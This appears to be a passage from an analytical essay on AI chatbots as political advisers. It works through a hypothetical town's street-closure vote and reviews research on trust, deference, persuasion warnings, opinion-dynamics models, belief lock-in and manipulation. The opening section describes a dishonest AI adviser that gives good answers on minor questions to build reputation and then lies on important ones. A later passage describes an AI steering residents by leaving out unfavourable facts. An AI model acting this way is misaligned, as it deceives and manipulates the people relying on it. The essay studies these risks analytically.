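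The board still gets at least three terms of good work from someone it would otherwise have rejected. Reputation can make a dishonest adviser useful for a long time. The adviser becomes dangerous when it has little future trust left to protect, or when one decision matters more than all the later ones.

In *Starting small to communicate*, Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020) found that when two parties' interests may conflict sharply, it is best for them to begin with minor decisions and gradually move to important ones. The party with doubtful motives behaves well because more valuable decisions lie ahead. In their model, that party receives the advice, but the same incentive could apply to an adviser. Someone who first asks an AI for recipes and later asks about elections is also starting small. She should expect good recipes from an honest adviser, but also from a dishonest one willing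 to wait for more important questions.

A listener may not recognise a lie even after the event, because honest advisers make mistakes too. In *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets*, Benabou and Laroque extended Sobel's model to advisers with imperfect information and found that an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out. The resident's calculation has the same weakness. One error divides her odds by 8, but five correct answers multiply them by almost 10, so an adviser could lie to her in one of every six answers and its reputation would still rise.

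A company could exploit users' trust in its AI even if the AI has no plan of its own. XYZ's *When chatbots become political advisers* points out that the company behind an AI could adjust it for or against a party at any moment. This possibility isn't evidence that a company has spent years building trust in order to exploit it, but it does mean that users should give a good record less weight when the company has an unusual amount to gain, for example when they ask how governments should regulate AI.

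### An honest adviser that avoids looking biased

Concern about reputation can also make an honest adviser less useful. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, gives the example of a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to deal with racism. If she says so, a policymaker may suspect that she is racist and discount her advice on other subjects. She may therefore recommend affirmative action against her judgement so that he will listen to her later.

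The same thing could happen in the town, and Morris's model shows how. Suppose the council will consult an adviser about two street closures, one after the other. It thinks the adviser is equally likely to be honest or to favour every closure regardless of the evidence. It also thinks the first closure is equally likely to be good or bad for the town. An honest adviser's evidence points the right way three times in four.

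1. If the adviser recommends against the closure, the council concludes that it is honest, because a biased adviser would never say that.
2. If the adviser recommends the closure, the council becomes more suspicious. Its confidence that the adviser is honest falls from 50% to 43% if the closure turns out well and to 20% if it turns out badly.
3. An honest adviser with evidence for the closure must therefore choose between giving good advice now and keeping the council's trust for the second decision.
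4. If the second decision is important enough, the honest adviser has an incentive to recommend against the first closure whatever the evidence says.
5. The council can work this out, so it stops learning anything from the advice.

In the second step, the adviser loses trust even when it was right. Once the council suspects bias, even truthful advice persuades it less. The adviser's evidence justifies 75% confidence in the closure, but its recommendation raises the council's confidence only from 50% to 58%, because a biased adviser would have recommended the same thing.

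In Morris's model, reputation can also make a biased adviser give less biased advice and help the council learn which kind of adviser it has. Whether these benefits outweigh the lost information depends on the model's parameter values.

The result also depends on which biases the council suspects. If it thought the adviser might be biased in either direction, and there were only two possible answers, an honest adviser could simply tell the truth. With a wider range of answers, Morris expects advice to cluster in the middle. AI companies are closer to this second situation, because some users suspect their models of leaning left and others of leaning right. President Trump's executive order against "woke AI", which XYZ mentions, gives companies another reason to worry about whether their models appear biased. A company could respond by training its model to give a cautious, middling answer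 to every contested question, even when the evidence clearly favours one side. Users might then mistake an answer that withholds information for a neutral one.

Morris also found that an adviser that cares enough about its reputation will tell the truth if it can prove afterwards what evidence it had. If an AI links to the traffic counts behind its recommendation, the council can check that evidence as well as the AI's motives.

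### When is it reasonable to defer?

Deference means adopting a source's view because the source holds it, without weighing the reasons oneself. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends deference against the idea that responsible thinkers should always work things out for themselves.

Zagzebski's argument begins with self-trust. Nobody can prove that their own senses and reasoning are reliable without using them, so everyone has to trust them to some extent. But other people have the same abilities, and some use them better on certain subjects. Zagzebski concludes that a person who trusts herself and recognises this cannot consistently refuse to trust those people.

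Zagzebski argues that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons on the question rather than be added to them. This is reasonable if the person has conscientiously judged that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working it out themselves. She adapts this idea, called preemption, from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority.

Suppose the resident is right about 70% of yes-or-no questions, the adviser is right about 95%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 32% of questions, and the adviser will be right in 89% of those cases. The appeal of always deferring is that she would be right 95% of the time instead of 70%.

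But she may know that some of her own beliefs are much more reliable than others. Suppose the AI tells her that no buses use the main street, but she catches one there every morning. If she is right 99% of the time about things she sees that often, the odds are about 5 to 1 that the AI is wrong. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey makes a similar objection to preemption, arguing that someone who has set aside all her own reasons has no way to notice that an authority has gone badly wrong. Lackey thinks people should instead treat experts as advisers and weigh their testimony with all the other evidence.

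A defender of Zagzebski can answer that the AI was never an authority on the buses, because the resident knows more about them. But the resident can recognize this only if she considers what she knows while deciding whether to defer, so the defender has conceded much of Lackey's point.

Christoph Jäger, another critic, argues that a good authority helps people understand the reasons for themselves. A resident who supports the closure only because an AI recommended it may be right, but she can't explain why to her neighbour, and she may not notice if a new bus route changes the case. Deference is also harder to defend on moral questions, because even if some people judge fairness better than others, residents have no agreed record by which to identify them.

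Zagzebski's argument from self-trust concerns people. It depends on others having the same abilities as oneself and using them conscientiously, and it is far from clear that a language model does. An AI's reliability might still justify deference without that argument, since people can reasonably rely on a calculator without thinking it conscientious. The AI's record would need to cover the kind of question now being asked, and users would need to have been able to notice any mistakes. They would also need some reason to think that nobody has more to gain from misleading them now than before.

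### Do people see AI as neutral and accurate?

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) includes a survey about Britain's 2024 general election. Of the respondents who had used chatbots for political information, 87% considered them accurate and 62% considered them politically neutral.

Sayeh Yousefi, Ben Tappin and Jens Koed Madsen surveyed more than 2,000 UK adults for a study announced in the London School of Economics' *How AI is shaping elections* (2026). More than 75% of respondents saw AI-generated information as neutral. About half called it "usually accurate" and about a quarter "completely accurate". Nearly one in five said they had changed their opinion about an issue or a politician after using a chatbot.

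The two surveys may have used different questions and sampled different groups, so the rise from 62% to 75% doesn't show that people have come to see AI as more neutral.

It is harder to tell whether people's trust in AI is well calibrated, meaning that they rely on an answer more when it is more likely to be right. Surveys can't show this, because a person may call chatbots accurate and still check everything important, or call them unreliable and follow their advice anyway.

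The indirect evidence is mixed. In the 2025 study, talking to an AI increased people's political knowledge about as much as searching the internet, so trusting AI with ordinary factual questions may be no worse than trusting a search. But anyone who thinks AI is "completely accurate" is trusting it too much, as Demos's invented expenses scandal shows. Misplaced trust matters more if people use AI to check other sources. In the 2026 survey, 35.8% of people who used AI for politics said they did so to fact-check information from elsewhere, the most common reason given.

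### Two warnings that reduced persuasion

Trust in an AI can fall quickly if people think it is politically biased against their side. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested this with 2,144 Americans who each believed at least one of six economic claims that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed not to make up evidence, then tried to persuade them of the economists' view in a three-round conversation.

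Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. Others also read about the politics of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans learned that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Both accounts were true, so the researchers could make the same company look like an ally of either party.

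People who saw no message reduced their agreement with the mistaken claim by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Those who read a message about both the training data and Altman reduced it by 0.86 points, so the message cut persuasion by 28% (uncertainty range 16% to 40%). It also cut the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34.4% to 22.1%. A message about the training data alone cut persuasion by 23%.

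This shows that a message can lower trust in an AI, but not that people were right to trust it less. The AI was defending a view that most economists hold, and the message contained no information about the quality of the AI's arguments. A politician could use the same method to protect a false belief from an accurate adviser.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning that doesn't mention a political party. It told participants that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them "to persuade or manipulate", and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, an AI then argued about housing policy or one of 15 other political topics, usually against the participant's initial view.

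The warnings cut the change in people's opinions by 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 60%. In the second experiment, also telling some participants which side the AI would take made no clear difference. Trust in AI in general fell by less than 1 point out of 100, which could easily be due to chance. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

That result is encouraging, because people became more careful with a persuasive AI without clearly losing trust in AI in general. But Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether people became better at telling good arguments from bad ones. The warned participants may have resisted everything the AI said, including what was true. The researchers also measured opinions immediately after a single conversation, so a warning may do less for someone who sees it every day and has stopped reading it.

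### Why some warnings fail

DiGiuseppe and Robison also tested a general notice, which had no detectable effect. Their margin of error rules out a reduction of more than about 17%, so chance alone probably doesn't explain why their result differs from Orchinik and Rand's.

| Warning | What people did with the AI | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| AI may be biased although its developers try to prevent it | Discussed economic claims | None detected |
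| Its training data favour the other party | Discussed economic claims | 23% less |
| The same, with details of Sam Altman's politics | Discussed economic claims | 28% less |
| AI can be prompted to persuade or manipulate | Discussed political issues | 48% less |
| The writing assistant is biased | Wrote about political issues with its suggestions | None detected |

The wording may explain much of the difference between the two general warnings. DiGiuseppe and Robison described bias as a flaw that developers try to correct, and called AI systems "helpful tools". Orchinik and Rand warned that someone might have set up the AI to manipulate the reader. People may resist an adviser more if they suspect manipulation than if they suspect a flaw. The topics also differed, and it may be easier to make people doubt an argument about family values than one about trade deficits.

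The failure in the writing-assistant study by Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues is harder to explain by wording or timing, since some participants learned that the AI was biased before they started writing. A more likely reason is that a writing assistant, unlike a conversation, doesn't let people disagree with the AI directly. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, participants who read the strongest message wrote more and argued back more, rather than just giving shorter answers or dismissing the AI.

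A writing assistant gives the user no argument to respond to. Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues suggest that people change their minds because they believe what they have written. If so, lowering their trust in the AI may come too late or fail to address the cause. To test this explanation, researchers could give the same warning to people who discuss the main street with an AI and to people who use one to write to the council.

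## What does one shared adviser do to a community's beliefs over time?

In simple mathematical models, an adviser that always gives the same answer can pull a whole community most of the way to its position, including people who never consult it. How far the community moves depends mainly on whether people hold on to the view they started with. A shared adviser also causes people to be wrong at the same time, so a community can make worse decisions even though each member is better informed. Some researchers also expect AI systems to learn opinions from their users and repeat them back until everyone is stuck with a false belief. Mathematics and simulations show how this could happen, but the evidence from real users is weak.

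### Averaging with the neighbours

The persuasion experiments measured people one at a time, but the town's residents also talk to each other. The simplest model of how opinions then spread is the DeGroot model, which the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. In each round of the model, every resident replaces her opinion with a weighted average of the opinions she hears, which may include her own. *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025) explains that a person's influence in this model comes from being listened to, and is greater if the listeners are influential themselves. An AI consulted only by the town's best-connected shopkeeper could therefore have more influence than one consulted by ten recluses.

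Suppose average support for closing the main street is 40 out of 100, and the AI's answers amount to a 60. Every resident gives the AI a weight of *e* = 0.02 and spreads the other 0.98 evenly over the whole town, an assumption called uniform mixing. Then

new average = 0.98 × old average + 0.02 × 60.

The first round moves the town's average from 40 to 40.4. The gap between the town and the AI starts at 20 points and shrinks by 2% each round, so after *t* rounds it is 20 × 0.98ᵗ. It falls to 10 points after about 34 rounds and to 2.7 points after 100.

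A round has no fixed length. If residents talk about the street once a week, 34 rounds take eight months and 100 take almost two years. At that rate, if the vote were six weeks away, the average would rise by only about 2 points before the vote.

The weight of 0.02 is also an assumption. For comparison, someone who starts at 40 and moves 13 points toward an AI arguing for 100 gives it a weight of 13 ÷ 60, or about 0.22. Hackenburg and colleagues found an effect of that size in 2026 with an AI instructed to persuade.

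In this model, *e* affects how fast the town's average moves but not where it ends up. Even if *e* were 0.001, the average would eventually reach 60. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, worked out when such a community learns the truth. Each person starts with an estimate that equals the truth plus an independent random error. The estimates then converge to a weighted average of the starting estimates, in which each person's weight is their influence. As the society grows, everyone's final estimate approaches the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks toward zero.

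Errors cancel out when everyone gives everyone else equal weight. But if everyone listens to one person, Golub and Jackson point out, the whole society ends up believing whatever that person thought at the start. The AI in the example is in that person's position. Because the residents' opinions don't affect the AI's, the 10,000 residents together have no influence on what the town believes in the long run, and the same would be true in a town of a million.

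This is bad for the town only if the residents would have done better without the AI. If they have all heard the same false rumour, their errors won't cancel out when their opinions are averaged, and the AI may be closer to the truth. A council also can't conclude that a view is right because the town quickly agreed on it, since Golub and Jackson found that the speed of agreement is unrelated to whether a society converges to the truth.

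### Residents who never ask

Now suppose only 1,000 of the 10,000 residents use the AI, and each gives it a weight of 0.2. The other 9,000 talk only to people in the town. The average weight on the AI is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, the same as before, so the town's average moves at the same rate.

After the first round, the users are at 44 and the non-users are still at 40. In the second round, the non-users hear the users' new opinions and move to 40.4. From then on, they stay about one round behind the users. After 100 rounds, the users are at 57.8 and the non-users at 57.3, so residents who have never opened the app have moved almost as far as those who use it all the time.

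In *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks*, Acemoglu, Como and colleagues (2010) proved a similar result for a much wider range of networks. They studied "stubborn agents", which influence others but never change their own opinions. These could represent media sources, political parties or opinion leaders. If opinions circulate quickly and only a small share of the network's links lead to stubborn agents, each stubborn agent influences most people about equally, whether or not it is in direct contact with them.

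The result depends on users and non-users talking to each other. Suppose instead that users talk only to other users, and that non-users give 1% of their weight to users' views and 99% to one another's. Users then close half the gap to the AI's view in about three rounds, while non-users take about 74. If the two groups never spoke, the non-users would stay at 40 and the town's average would stop at 42. Polls show that many voters expect to learn about candidates from friends and family, but they don't measure how much of a chatbot's answer is preserved when one person repeats it to another.

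Retelling can also make an answer more convincing than it should be. People in the DeGroot model don't correct for repetition. If three neighbours tell a resident that trade rose in 14 of 20 towns, and all three got the figure from the same AI, she counts it three times. Real people seem to make this mistake to some extent. Golub and Jackson cite laboratory experiments by Choi, Gale and Kariv in which people in three-person networks handled simple cases fairly well, but were worse at judging information that was repeated or that came second-hand from an uncertain source. A chatbot's answer passed on by neighbours is often both repeated and hard to trace.

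### Holding on to a first view

In the DeGroot model, a lifelong opponent of the closure can end up supporting it without being drawn back to her old opinion. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen changed the model so that people can keep some attachment to their initial view. Hegselmann and Krause analyse both models in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*.

Suppose that in every round each resident gives a weight of 0.08 to her own first opinion, 0.02 to the AI and 0.90 to the rest of the town. The average stops moving when

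average = 0.90 × average + 0.08 × 40 + 0.02 × 60.

This gives 0.10 × average = 4.4, so the average settles at 44. The AI now shifts the town's average by 4 points instead of 20, no matter how long people use it. Almost all of the shift happens in the first 30 rounds.

The final average is a compromise between the residents' first opinions and the AI's position, and only the ratio of the two weights matters. With the weight on the AI fixed at 0.02, the results are:

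| Weight on one's own first opinion | Where the town's average settles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60 |
| 0.005 | 56 |
| 0.02 | 50 |
| 0.08 | 44 |
| 0.18 | 42 |

The most important assumption is therefore whether people keep being pulled back toward their first opinions. The best evidence is the ten-month follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which only 14% of the AI's effect remained. This drift back has two possible explanations. People may have returned to their own earlier view, as in Friedkin and Johnsen's version. Or their friends and family, who had never talked to the AI, may have drawn them back, which would also happen in the DeGroot model.

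The two explanations predict different outcomes for a shared adviser. The participants were scattered across Britain, so the people around them had not changed their opinions. In a town where everyone has the same adviser, the neighbours will have moved too, and there may be nobody to draw a resident back. The follow-up therefore fits both a town that settles at 44 and one that ends up at 60. Researchers could test which outcome occurs by giving the AI to everyone in some communities and to nobody in others.

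Even a strong attachment to first opinions protects only the opinions people already have. Many residents may never have thought about the street before the council proposed closing it. If they form their first opinion by asking the AI, their attachment will keep them close to what the AI told them.

The same is true when newcomers and children adopt whatever the town believes at the time. Suppose the average settles at 44, and the next generation takes 44 as its first opinion. With the same weights, that generation settles at 47.2 and the next at 49.8. Each generation closes a fifth of the remaining gap, although its average opinion moves by no more than 4 points.

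### Rival sources and people who won't listen

A second source that never changes also limits the AI's influence. Suppose the local newspaper opposes the closure and stands at 20. If residents give the newspaper and the AI equal weight and have no attachment to their first opinions, the average settles at 40, halfway between the two. If they give the newspaper half as much weight as the AI, the average settles at about 47. If they stop reading the newspaper, the average eventually goes to 60. An AI can therefore gain a lot of influence without changing its answers, because people drop their other sources.

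A community's average opinion doesn't show how individual opinions change. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, people meet one at a time and at random. If two stubborn agents disagree, residents' opinions never settle, because someone who has just heard the newspaper's view may hear the AI's an hour later. Disagreement lasts even though residents keep talking and changing their minds.

A constant influence can also improve a group's beliefs. *Truth and Cognitive Division of Labour* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2006) treats the truth as a constant that attracts the opinions of people who look for evidence, while others only exchange opinions. Hegselmann and Krause proved that if everyone has even a tiny inclination to seek the truth, the group will agree on it under fairly weak conditions. Under certain conditions, a single truth seeker can lead everyone there. The equations are the same if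 the constant is false, so a shared adviser could lead a community to agree on its view whether that view is accurate or not.

People may also ignore sources they strongly disagree with. In what Hegselmann and Krause call a bounded confidence model, each person averages only the opinions within a certain distance of her own. In *Bounded Confidence, Radical Groups, and Charismatic Leaders*, Hegselmann simulated 50 ordinary people and a source whose extreme opinion never changed. Making the source stronger sometimes left it with fewer followers.

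In an example with two residents, giving the AI more weight prevents it from persuading both. One resident's opinion starts at 42 and the other's at 25, and each listens only to opinions within 20 points of her own. The AI's opinion is fixed at 60, so at first only the first resident listens to it. If she counts it as one person, she moves slowly and stays within 20 points of the second resident. After three rounds the second resident has reached about 42 and listens to the AI too, and both eventually reach 60. If the first resident counts the AI as ten people, she moves to 56 in one round. The second resident has then reached only 33.5, which is more than 20 points from both the first resident and the AI, so she stays there permanently.

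Hegselmann's results are preliminary. He ran one simulation for each combination of settings, always with evenly spaced starting opinions, and warns that this could hide important effects. Also, people in the persuasion experiments didn't ignore an AI they disagreed with, although a resident who distrusts the AI can choose not to open it.

### Wrong together

When many people rely on the same source, they can all make the same mistake. This is called correlated error, and it matters most on questions that have a right answer, such as whether the closure would reduce the shops' takings.

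Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question. Each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, because 51 or more people are very unlikely to be wrong at once. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 how a group can be much more accurate than its members.

Now suppose all 101 follow one AI that is right 90% of the time. Every voter is better informed than before, yet the majority is right only 90% of the time. The majority would make about ten mistakes instead of two in 100 decisions.

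Not everyone has to follow the AI for this to happen. If some voters follow it and the rest use their own judgement, the results are:

| Voters who follow the AI, out of 101 | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 5 | 99% |
| 10 | 98% |
| 20 | 93% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 101 | 90% |

In a group of 101 voters, each is right 60% of the time alone and 90% of the time if she follows the AI. A few followers make the majority slightly more accurate, because they are better informed and the others can outvote them when the AI is wrong. With 30 followers, the others can rarely outvote them, since 51 of the remaining 71 voters would have to be right. But no single voter has a reason to stop following the AI, because following it makes her more likely to be right whatever the others do.

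Relying on one source also makes mistakes harder to discover. Suppose 100 towns face the same question about their main streets. If all the voters judge independently, about two towns will get it wrong, and they can learn from the other 98. If all the voters follow the same AI, there is a 90% chance that every town gets it right and a 10% chance that every town gets it wrong. Because the towns that share an AI all make the same choice, they can't discover a mistake by comparing their results.

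The 98% figure probably overstates how accurate voters would be without AI. Real voters are not independent, because they already share newspapers, rumours and friends. They may also do worse than a coin toss on some questions. If each voter were right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 independent voters would be right about 2% of the time, and an AI that was right 90% of the time would do far better. An AI that was right 99% of the time would beat even the independent voters in the first example.

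If half the voters switched to another company's AI, the voters' errors would become more independent only to the extent that the two systems make different mistakes. But current models tend to lean in similar directions.

### When the adviser learns from its users

So far the AI's position has stayed at 60, but real systems change. Developers train new models on recent text and on users' reactions to earlier answers, which creates a possible loop:

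1. Residents adopt part of the AI's view.
2. They write letters and posts that reflect it, and give good ratings to answers that agree with it.
3. A developer uses those texts and ratings to train the next model.
4. The next model gives similar answers, and residents take them as confirmation.

In the DeGroot model, suppose the AI moves 2% of the way toward the town's average each round while the town moves 2% of the way toward the AI. They meet halfway between their starting positions. Compared with an AI that never moves, this one has half as much influence on the outcome, but the gap closes about twice as fast.

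An AI that hundreds of millions of people use would still be almost constant for any one town, because the town's letters and ratings would be a tiny part of the training data. But the AI's position would partly reflect what people elsewhere believe, so a community with unusual opinions could drift toward the average of other communities. For the world as a whole, the two-way version is more realistic.

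Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that the loop can do more harm than this. They suggest it will eventually lead a population to agree on false beliefs that are then very hard to correct. In their model, each user repeatedly measures an unknown quantity, with random errors, and gives the AI an estimate and a level of confidence in it. The AI combines everyone's estimates and sends back the result.

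The problem is double-counting. The AI's answer already includes a user's own estimate, but she treats the answer as independent evidence and becomes more confident. She then reports her higher confidence to the AI, which counts her original estimate again.

Whether this gets out of hand depends on trust. Let λ₁ be the share of each user's stated confidence that the AI accepts, and λ₂ the share of the AI's stated confidence that each user accepts. If one user reports one unit of evidence, the AI counts it as λ₁ units, and each user who hears the answer counts it as λ₁λ₂ units. In a group of *N* that consists of the AI and *N* − 1 users, the original unit has become

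(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

units after one trip around the loop. If this factor is 1.1, old evidence grows 117-fold in 50 trips and swamps anything new. If it is 0.9, only half a percent is left after 50 trips. Qiu and colleagues prove that when the factor is above 1, the probability that the group's beliefs converge to the truth is zero. When it is 1 or less, they are certain to converge to it. With 100 users, λ₁ and λ₂ need to be only slightly above 0.1 for the group to fail.

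Chance errors in the first few rounds are enough to cause this, even if the AI has no slant and nobody intends it. But the result is less alarming than it sounds, for two reasons.

A false belief here means any belief other than the exact truth, and the proof doesn't establish how large the error will be. If the early errors of 10,000 residents are independent, most will cancel out, and the town may become far too confident in an estimate that is nearly right. A misconception that most residents share from the start would do more damage, because it wouldn't cancel out.

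The threshold may also be harder to cross in a large group than it looks. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight when there are more opinions. If the AI did the same and took a plain average, λ₁ would be 1 ÷ (*N* − 1), and the factor would equal λ₂ whatever the size of the group. Beliefs would then lock in only if people trusted the AI's stated confidence more than their own. Some people do defer to AI this way, but that is a much stronger condition than a trust of 0.1. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that fact-checking, and AI abilities that don't come from human opinions, could keep a community's beliefs from locking in.

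### Simulated communities

Qiu and colleagues tested whether the loop works in ordinary language by simulating a community of 100 people, all played by a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. Another copy of the model played an authority. The simulated people held opinions on one of four topics from the Reddit forum r/changemyview, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority read everyone's opinions and wrote a combined statement. The simulated people then updated their opinions, with instructions about how far to trust the authority. They believed the authority was an expert, although all its opinions came from them.

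Opinions converged on all four topics, ending near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one simulation, about the legacy of US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions started in two camps with an average close to 0.5. After 200 rounds, nearly everyone was near 0.9.

Averaging can't explain that result, because if the authority had reported the average and everyone had moved toward it, the group would have ended up near 0.5. The way the language model summarised or revised opinions must have pushed them toward one end. The language model may exaggerate whichever view is slightly more popular, or it may favour one side on these topics. Either would matter if real advisers did it too, but both are different from the double-counting in the mathematical model.

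A simulated person may also give in to other people's opinions more easily than a real one. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 language models with 341 people from an earlier experiment. The people had rated how strongly they believed statements about immigration or about oil and fuel, seen other participants' ratings, and then had a chance to change their own. The researchers gave each model every participant's age, personality scores and similar details, and put it through the same steps.

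The models changed their ratings more than the people did, and 11 of the 12 followed the group more closely. The correlation between how far a participant was from the others and how far they then moved toward them was about 0.32 for people, and averaged 0.47 for the six models that answer without a separate reasoning stage. Whether a person changed their ratings only weakly matched whether their simulated copy did. None of the models was GPT-4.1-Nano, so the comparison doesn't refute the simulation. But it suggests that a town of language models would agree sooner than a town of people, and might agree on things that people never would.

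### What people typed to ChatGPT

Qiu and colleagues also looked for the loop in WildChat, a record of 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year through a public website. They reasoned that if the loop exists, the ideas in people's messages should become less varied, especially after OpenAI replaced a model with a version trained on newer data.

They extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the ends of the branches and broad categories nearer the root. To measure variety, they picked pairs of concepts and found the smallest category that contained both. In a tree of a million concepts, if every pair met in a category of 1,000, the diversity score would be

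1 − log(1,000,000 ÷ 1,000) ÷ log(1,000,000) = 0.5.

A score of 1 means the concepts are unrelated, and 0 means they are identical. The researchers focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

The first result was mixed. Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. A loop that narrows everyone's ideas should have reduced diversity in both groups. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, but they don't think this fully explains the difference.

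The second result fits the hypothesis better. The researchers checked whether the trend in diversity bent suddenly on the day the website switched to a new version, because most other influences change gradually. On their main measure, the trend bent downward at all three switches they could test, though other measures gave unclear results for one of them.

Qiu and colleagues then followed the most active 1% of users individually, to check that the change didn't just come from different people using the site. Diversity fell after new versions on all six measures, but the fall was statistically significant on only two, and the main measure wasn't one of them. They describe their evidence as preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred.

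Even if new versions did cause the drops, that wouldn't show that anyone's beliefs had changed. A new model may be better at certain tasks, so people ask it about those more often. The scores also describe which ideas people mention rather than what they think of them. A user who wants help defending the death penalty and one who wants help attacking it may look much the same on this measure. And a year leaves little time for opinions to pass from a model to its users, into new training data and back to users.

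Hewitt and colleagues didn't find the expected narrowing after single conversations either. That doesn't rule out a slow effect over years of use, but the strongest evidence for lock-in still comes from mathematical models and simulations of people.

### Whose opinions the model takes up

Qiu and colleagues' model gives every user the same influence on the AI. But Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) found in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* that language models accept arguments much more readily from some users than from others.

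The researchers tested four open models from the Qwen and Llama families. One set of conversations used arguments from real people on Debate.org, a site for structured debates. In about 150,000 others, language models played users with a range of political views. The researchers counted how often the tested model accepted or amplified a user's argument.

The models accepted simulated users' positions more often as the conversation went on. When users argued for whatever their politics implied, acceptance rose over five turns from 48% to 82% for left-wing users and from 9% to 19% for radical-right users. Part of that gap arose because the models' answers already leaned progressive. But even when users argued for the same conservative position, the models accepted it from 37% of left-wing users and only 11% of radical-right users. The users gave different reasons for the position, so the models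 may have been responding to the arguments rather than to the people.

These changes happen within one conversation and don't alter the model itself. They would affect other users only if a developer trained a later model on the results. Suppose a developer kept just the conversations in which the model had accepted the user's argument. With real arguments from Debate.org, that happened for 39.0% of left-wing users and 15.5% of right-wing users. A community with equal numbers of both would then supply

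39.0 ÷ (39.0 + 15.5) ≈ 72%

of the training conversations from the left. The next model would learn from a town that looked much more left-wing than the real one. There is no evidence that any developer selects conversations this way, but ratings from users who like being agreed with could have a similar effect.

Elbouanani and colleagues also tested how published text affects a new model trained on it. They took 52,304 topics covered by both Wikipedia and Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI generates with Grok, and trained copies of the same model on one version or the other. After training on Wikipedia, the smaller of two Qwen models accepted arguments from left-wing users 13.1 percentage points more often than arguments from right-wing users. After training on Grokipedia, it accepted arguments from left-wing users 1.2 points less often than those from right-wing users. For the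 larger model, the gap was 8.6 points after training on Wikipedia and close to zero after training on Grokipedia.

So text written by one company's AI can change whose arguments another AI accepts. This is direct evidence for one step of the loop, but the training was far more concentrated than usual. The researchers trained each copy on a single encyclopedia's political articles, whereas a developer building a new model mixes such pages with far more text from other sources. The experiment also had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether users of the two copies would have come to believe different things.

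## When is such influence legitimate, and when is it manipulation or domination?

An adviser that changes a town's vote with true and relevant arguments is usually not manipulating anyone, but whoever controls it may still have unaccountable power over the town. Four questions help to judge such influence, and the same conversation can pass on one and fail on another. Does the adviser exploit weaknesses in people's reasoning? Could the people it persuades explain and revise their new view without its help? Could someone steer the adviser without answering to those affected? Does opinion move as it would in a fair discussion?

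In the earlier example of a close town vote, the closure would lose by 5,100 to 4,900, and 800 of the residents ask the AI about it. The AI tells them that trade grew in 14 of 20 towns that closed their main streets and fell in the other six, that fewer pedestrians were injured, and that the buses would need a new route. All of this is true, and the AI links to the evidence. If 150 of them switch from opposing the closure to supporting it, the closure wins by 5,050 to 4,950.

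### Does it exploit weaknesses in reasoning?

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it if they tried. Rational persuasion openly offers reasons that people can examine. Coercion is also open, but it leaves people only one reasonable option. On this definition, a cafeteria that puts its healthiest food at eye level so that people take it without thinking is plausibly manipulating them, but a nutrition label isn't manipulative.

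The AI in the example passes this test because it influences residents only through arguments that they can all read and check. But suppose it mentions the 14 towns where trade grew and deliberately leaves out the six where it fell. Every sentence would still be true, but residents couldn't easily notice the omission.

An AI has to leave some facts out of any answer, but that doesn't entitle it to select facts for the sake of a particular result. A company might argue that it does, and some defenders of nudges (small changes in how choices are presented) argue in a similar way. They point out that a surgeon has to mention either an operation's 90% survival rate or its 10% death rate first, so she may as well pick the order that leads to the better decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) replies with the example of a crowded subway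 car, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other but still aren't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door.

Defining manipulation as hidden influence leaves out some of what people call manipulation, such as a teenager's open nagging for a phone. In 2025, the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed a broader theory that manipulation works by getting someone to make a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the Mistake Account. The mistake may be a false belief, an inappropriate emotion, or acting against one's own better judgement, as a worn-down parent does. Philosophers still dispute whether all manipulative pressure works through this last kind of mistake.

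Noggle's theory sets a stricter standard for persuasive AI than the definition by Susser and colleagues. If a resident takes a long list of facts as proof of a strong case without weighing them, she is making a mistake, even if every fact is true. Under Noggle's theory, an AI that wrote long answers to cause this mistake would be manipulating her.

### What if nobody intended it?

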